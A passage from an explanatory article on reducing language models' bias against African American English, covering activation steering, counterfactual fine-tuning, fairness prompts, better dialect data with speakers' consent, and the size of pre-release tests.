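The side effects seem small at the chosen strength. Perplexity on standard text rose by less than 5 per cent for five models and by 19 per cent for Phi-3. Scores on general knowledge and maths tests changed by at most 2.5 points, but the tests had only 500 and 200 questions, too few to rule out a small loss. At the highest strength, the two Phi models became noticeably worse at continuing standard English.

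The strongest evidence comes from three native speakers of AAE, who compared continuations of 200 posts without knowing which ones came from a steered model. They thought the steered version matched the writer's dialect better in 73 per cent of judgements and the ordinary version in 10 per cent. Although imitation has often produced caricatures, they called only 5 per cent of the steered continuations exaggerated, compared with 35 per cent of the ordinary ones. The three speakers belonged to the research team, however, so the test is worth repeating with outsiders.

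Steering therefore helps with the third standard, a reply in the user's own variety. It would suit a phone that completes text messages. The researchers did not test whether it helps a model answer AAE questions correctly, and it could hurt the shop worker by introducing AAE into her cover letter. A chatbot would need to use it only when the user wants it. They add that anyone could reverse the steering direction and make the bias worse.

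### Training a model to give both dialects the same score

Kondapally and colleagues, who found larger gaps when a model rated two tweets side by side, also tried to reduce the gaps with counterfactual fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give AAE tweets the same scores it had given the standard versions. If the model had rated a standard tweet 4 for intelligence and its AAE counterpart 3, the target for both became 4.

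When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for about half of the twelve traits. When it rated them in pairs, the gap shrank for four traits (determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression) and grew for the other eight. The target scores came from tweets rated alone, so the model may have learned to give certain scores in that situation without learning to ignore dialect when comparing tweets.

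Even for single tweets, it isn't clear which traits improved. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the successes, but in its detailed results, the gaps for both grew.

The flaws in the tweet translations also affect the targets. If the model learns to give a tweet full of swearing the same politeness rating as its cleaned-up translation, it learns to ignore swearing as well as dialect. More carefully matched pairs would avoid this.

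Kondapally and colleagues also tried telling the model to rate both dialects fairly. This reduced the gaps for pairs of tweets and for several traits of single tweets, sometimes more than fine-tuning did. The effect varied with the wording of the instruction and from run to run, so they consider it less reliable. A letting agency that uses a model to rank applicants couldn't safely depend on either method.

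### Better dialect data

All these methods adjust a finished model. *The Dialect Tax* concludes that closing the gap will require new ways of training models, because differences appear at every stage from the token list to the reward model. The paper doesn't test a new training method, so its conclusion is a reasonable guess about where to look for a solution.

Training models on more AAE would give them practice in reading it. In the steering study, fine-tuning on 7,000 pairs was enough to raise the share of AAE endings by 6 to 12 points, which is encouraging. But choosing a likely ending is much easier than giving sound legal advice. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, adding dialect examples to training can also lower accuracy in standard English, so developers would have to test models in both.

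The kind of data matters as much as the amount. Tweets and song lyrics contain few requests for help, and much of the text that classifiers label as AAE isn't AAE. Developers could pay speakers to write questions they would really ask and explain what they meant. For "I been paid him", a speaker would explain that the payment happened long ago. Speakers could then judge the answers, so that the reward model learns from people who understood the question.

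Such data raises a question of consent. One participant in the video experiment disliked the idea of AI using AAE, especially if it came from "someone who isn't Black". Others might agree to help a chatbot understand AAE but not write it. Developers can offer that choice, because a model can read a dialect without replying in it.

### Tests before release

Developers need similar data to find out whether a remedy works. OpenAI's reassuring results for ChatGPT concern users' names, not dialect. Before each release, developers could compare a model's answers to the same prompts in AAE, casual standard English and formal standard English, and report the accuracy for each version as well as the gaps.

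The test would also have to be large. Suppose that in one pair out of ten, a model solves one version of the problem and fails the other. With the 1,216 pairs in ReDial, the margin of error for the gap is about 1.8 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of three points but too large to confirm that a remedy has reduced it to one. A margin of half a point would take about 15,000 pairs.
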